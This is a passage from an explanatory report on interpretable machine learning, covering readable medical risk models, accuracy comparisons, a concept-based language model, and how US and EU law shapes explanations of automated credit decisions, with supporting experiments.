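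*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the researchers asked doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk, so they usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to hospital, often to intensive care. That treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

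The neural networks had been trained on the same data, so they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team could have corrected the networks for asthma but did not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, because they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

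In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model, which they trained and tested on records of 14,199 patients. It replaces each weight with a curve:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for some pairs of features

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))

The model has 56 terms, and doctors can view each one as a graph. One extra point on a graph's risk scale multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. A doctor can set that graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. The graphs also showed lower risks for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

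Removing the asthma term does not reveal the true risk. Few asthmatic patients went without hospital care, so the data contain little evidence of what would happen to them at home, and an expert has to choose the new value. The repair may also lower the model's measured accuracy, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know who would die without it.

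A post hoc explanation might also have exposed the asthma pattern. Rudin accepts that one would have revealed a similar fault in a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays. She may be too optimistic, because saliency maps often failed to alert people to hospital tags they did not already suspect in experiments by Adebayo's team. The readable model's more certain advantage is that it calculates its predictions from its graphs, so a doctor who changes a graph knows exactly how the predictions will change.

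### The cost in accuracy

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. DARPA's 2016 announcement of its explainability program included a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose, but Rudin points out that the chart had no units and no data behind it.

Caruana and colleagues compared readable and complex models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of records used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

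| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Sum of curves with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model did as well as or better than both complex ones. The comparison leaves out neural networks, which in the 1990s scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia data. That would make them roughly as accurate as the sum of curves. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was much larger, with neural networks at 0.86 and logistic regression at 0.77, so the simplest readable models can be much less accurate than complex ones.

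The hospital-return model is also "readable" only in a loose sense, since it has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody would study them all, so a doctor sees the terms that matter most for one patient. One patient had a predicted 93% chance of returning, and the largest contributions came from earlier hospital stays, 40 in total and 19 in the past year. This list looks much like a list of SHAP scores, except that its numbers are the actual terms the model adds up.

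For predicting reoffending, Rudin presents a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program found these rules by searching for the list that minimises:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules produced correct and false alarms at rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can also see that the rules treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and can object.

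COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would itself be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a complex model and then explain it, but Rudin reports that readable models predicted default as well as complex ones. A team that included Rudin won a prize with an early version of the points table that Chen and colleagues later described.

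Rudin suggests that accurate readable models may be common because many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture, and a large set could still contain only complicated models. Even when a simple one exists, finding it can require difficult computation and experts in the subject. Rudin would therefore require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the complexity is worthwhile.

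Reading a model can also improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation, but the network also learns what counts as similar, and a reader cannot see why it matched two patches.

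### A language model that works through concepts

Madsen and colleagues have applied the same idea to language with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. A language model normally converts text into a long list of numbers and calculates its next words from that list. Steerling-8B has to split the list into parts first, so that the score for each possible word is a sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

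The model has more than 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". An automated system tagged the training text with them, and training rewarded the model for recognising the tagged concepts and for leaving little in the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each prediction. The score is a simple sum, so each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly.

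The researchers trained smaller models with and without the concepts and concluded that the concepts reduce efficiency only slightly and that the loss does not grow with scale. However, the parts that handle the concepts made up most of the smallest models, which distorts the trend. On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The other models had used two to 16 times as much computing power, so the concepts may account for only part of the gap. The comparison included none of the leading models of 2026.

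The decision to keep the remainder does show a trade-off. The researchers tried leaving it out, so that every prediction passed entirely through the concepts, but this made the model much less capable.

Concepts account for about 88% of the size of the word scores, but that figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which a person cannot read. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The part of the network that determines which concepts apply to a text is as hard to follow as any other language model. If Steerling-8B recommended refusing a loan, a reader might see that a concept for debt had contributed, but not how the model determined that the concept applied. The researchers say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

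Users can strengthen or suppress a concept, much as doctors could redraw the asthma graph, but with more side effects. In a test of an early version, strengthening a concept made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the writing was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Further training raised the scores for strengthened concepts to 1.25 for prominence and 1.06 for quality.

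### Do people use a readable model better?

A readable model may still fail to improve decisions, as it did in the apartment experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Only some participants saw the weights. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

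People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped with ordinary apartments, because the model's estimates were better than the participants' own.

The researchers also included an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced this apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The invented apartment had no true price, but people who saw the weights also made larger errors on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

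In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, visible weights did make them worse again, but the effect essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The weights had apparently distracted people from the apartment. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases and showing the model's workings only on request.

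These participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and experts might do better. But the weights described the model exactly, so even a faithful explanation does not guarantee a better decision.

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule discussed that one surprising rule in a meeting, before anyone used the model on patients, whereas the apartment participants had to consider the weights and the apartment together, case after case. A readable model also helped the researchers who ran the apartment experiments. They saw from the large weight on bathrooms where the model would go wrong, and used that to choose the apartments that misled their participants.

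## Do legally required explanations tell people why a decision was made?

Legally required explanations usually tell people which factors counted against them, but often don't tell them enough to challenge the decision or get a different one next time. US lenders must list their main reasons for refusing credit, and EU law requires an explanation of how an automated decision used the person's data. Current methods can produce accurate reasons, but the reasons an applicant receives depend on choices the law mostly leaves to the lender.

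### What US lenders must disclose

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why in an adverse action notice. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The notice must give specific "principal reasons", so the lender cannot just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limits.

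Shanklin and colleagues argue that the official interpretation of Regulation B requires explanations to be faithful. Under that interpretation, the lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons. A lender can therefore accurately and lawfully give "length of credit history" as a reason without telling the applicant how long a history would have been enough.

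In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, said that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including one on the proper use of its sample notices. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) did not dispute the content of any of them. The agency's general reason was that it no longer wanted to issue guidance of this kind.

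In April 2026 the CFPB also changed Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the new rule, which takes effect on 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a policy that unintentionally harmed a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the notice requirement and the ban on deliberate discrimination.

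A lender that uses a neural network in late 2026 must still give accurate, specific reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require them. But lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit warning that complexity is no excuse. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets sees a similar gap in guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group complains that the guidance ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

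### What EU law adds

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the firm had to provide (case C-203/22).

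According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the ruling requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because few people could follow either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims trade secrecy must still show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

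The ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable, but the GDPR right covers only significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The Court read this condition broadly in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A decision could still fall outside the right if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other information. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers more cases because it requires only that automated processing be involved. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation, put their case to a person and request a review.

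Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, credit, and life and health insurance. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it should matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had seen an AI ranking than to a borrower.

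It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests it kept its original date of August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027.

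### How a bank could pick its reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo propose a way to choose the reasons listed in US notices to refused credit applicants. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It uses baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a version of Shapley values, to divide their difference in risk among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest contributions. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the method.

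The researchers tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with a neural network that refused anyone whose estimated risk of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had an estimated risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile, which had favourable values on every factor. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference and recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's record) for 36%, so a notice with two reasons would list those two.

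However, most of this difference had nothing to do with the refusal. The method measures risk in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default:

- Applicant compared with the reference: −0.88 − (−4.12) = 3.24
- Applicant compared with the approval limit: −0.88 − (−1.10) = 0.22

The applicant needed to make up only about 7% of the difference to be approved. The rest separated a barely acceptable applicant from an excellent one. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and their effect was roughly linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough. But the notice would emphasize credit history most, which the applicant can lengthen only by waiting.

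### A different reference, different reasons

The choice of reference can also change which reasons appear. Suppose a simpler model adds 0.2 to an applicant's risk score for each year less of credit history, 0.3 for each recent inquiry, and 0.2 for every 10% of their card limits in use. The table compares an invented applicant with two approved references.

| | Applicant | Strong reference | Borderline reference | Contribution, strong reference | Contribution, borderline reference |
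|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 4 years | 16 years | 5 years | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Card limits in use | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A two-reason notice lists credit history and inquiries when the strong reference is used, and inquiries and card use when the borderline reference is used. Both notices describe the model correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice supports a reference close to the approval limit, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to show the applicant where it fell short. The official interpretation also accepts a comparison with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. But it accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants too, so the law permits a borderline reference without requiring one. Nair and colleagues'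 method works with any reference. They point out that using the nearest approvable profile would show each applicant the smallest sufficient change, but the lender would then have to explain a different reference to each customer.

The reasons a notice gives also depend on whether related factors are grouped. Another of Nair and colleagues' applicants had an estimated risk of 86%. When the researchers scored every factor separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31%), the total amount overdue (29%) and credit history (26.5%). A two-reason notice would in effect have listed late payment twice and omitted credit history. After the researchers combined the overlapping measures, late payment contributed 76% and credit history 30%, with small negative contributions from other factors, so the notice would list both.

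The law gives less guidance on explaining factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when an applicant has both. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
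| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the 4 equally, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But improving either of the unlisted factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for card use, which is unlisted, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone does not always work either. Suppose the model added 4 if an applicant had a short history, high card use, or both. For someone with both, improving one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat such factors, and that a lender using B-Shap needs to justify its choice. Listing the pair as a single reason would work in both examples, although applicants might find it harder to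 understand.

### Contesting, exposing and improving

To contest an error, people need to see the data the lender used. A notice that lists "recent inquiries" may prompt someone to check their record, but the notice need not state how many inquiries the lender counted. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct it. Under the ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, people must also be able to learn which of their data the firm used.

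A model can produce a poor decision even when its data is correct. SmarterArticles describes work by three German researchers who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. For instance, a B-Shap contribution does not show whether a factor deserved the weight the model gave it. A person who contests a decision because of that weight therefore needs someone with the authority to reconsider it, as the Consumer Credit Directive provides.

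US notices were originally meant partly to expose discrimination. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This can work only if the reasons are faithful, since a lender could otherwise cite a harmless-looking factor to hide its use of race. Even faithful reasons may not reveal that a factor is a proxy for race. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending.

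Detecting such proxies requires comparing groups. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

To learn what to change, applicants need to know which changes would be enough and which of those they can make. A counterfactual explanation can tell them this, and the Court of Justice has suggested something similar. A list of principal reasons does so only by chance, because US lenders do not have to state amounts and the largest contribution may come from something the applicant cannot change. But a counterfactual is less useful for finding mistakes, because it may not mention the incorrect entry. A lender that wanted to serve all three aims would need to disclose the data it used, describe a change that would be enough, and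 publish comparisons between groups.

### Can people use the explanations?

Few studies have examined whether explanations help consumers contest financial decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence, an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals: one recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have, one refused someone earning £180,000 because of a single factor, and one ignored an income of £280,000.

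Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first, a data overview, listed all the available information, its sources and the average for past applicants. The second, a factor list, showed only the factors the algorithm had considered and how important each one was. The third combined the two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination. The table gives the percentage who judged correctly and the percentage who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision.

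| Explanation | All five cases | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Ignored income | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data overview | 82 | 92 | 77 | 51 | 72 |
| Factor list | 79 | 94 | 71 | 40 | 78 |
| Combination | 78 | 94 | 71 | 36 | 76 |
| Combination and rule | 75 | 92 | 59 | 31 | 76 |

Almost everyone caught the wrong data, which they could check against the applicant's profile. But the more participants learned about how the algorithm worked, the less often they challenged its poor reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule was sensible. Participants did about equally well on the correct refusal whichever explanation they saw, so they were not simply accepting more refusals of every kind.

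The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong, but a real lender might have had good reasons to refuse a high earner with a debt in collection. Someone whose own loan was at stake would probably read more carefully, but might also be quicker to believe the lender was wrong.

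Participants who saw the decision rule were 16 percentage points more likely than those who saw the data overview to find the information sufficient, yet they made the most mistakes. Choosing an explanation by asking customers whether they like it would therefore have led to the wrong choice. UK rules do not specifically require lenders to explain how AI is used to assess creditworthiness, but they require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make good decisions. A test of refusal letters would need to include some with known errors and count how many people challenge them.
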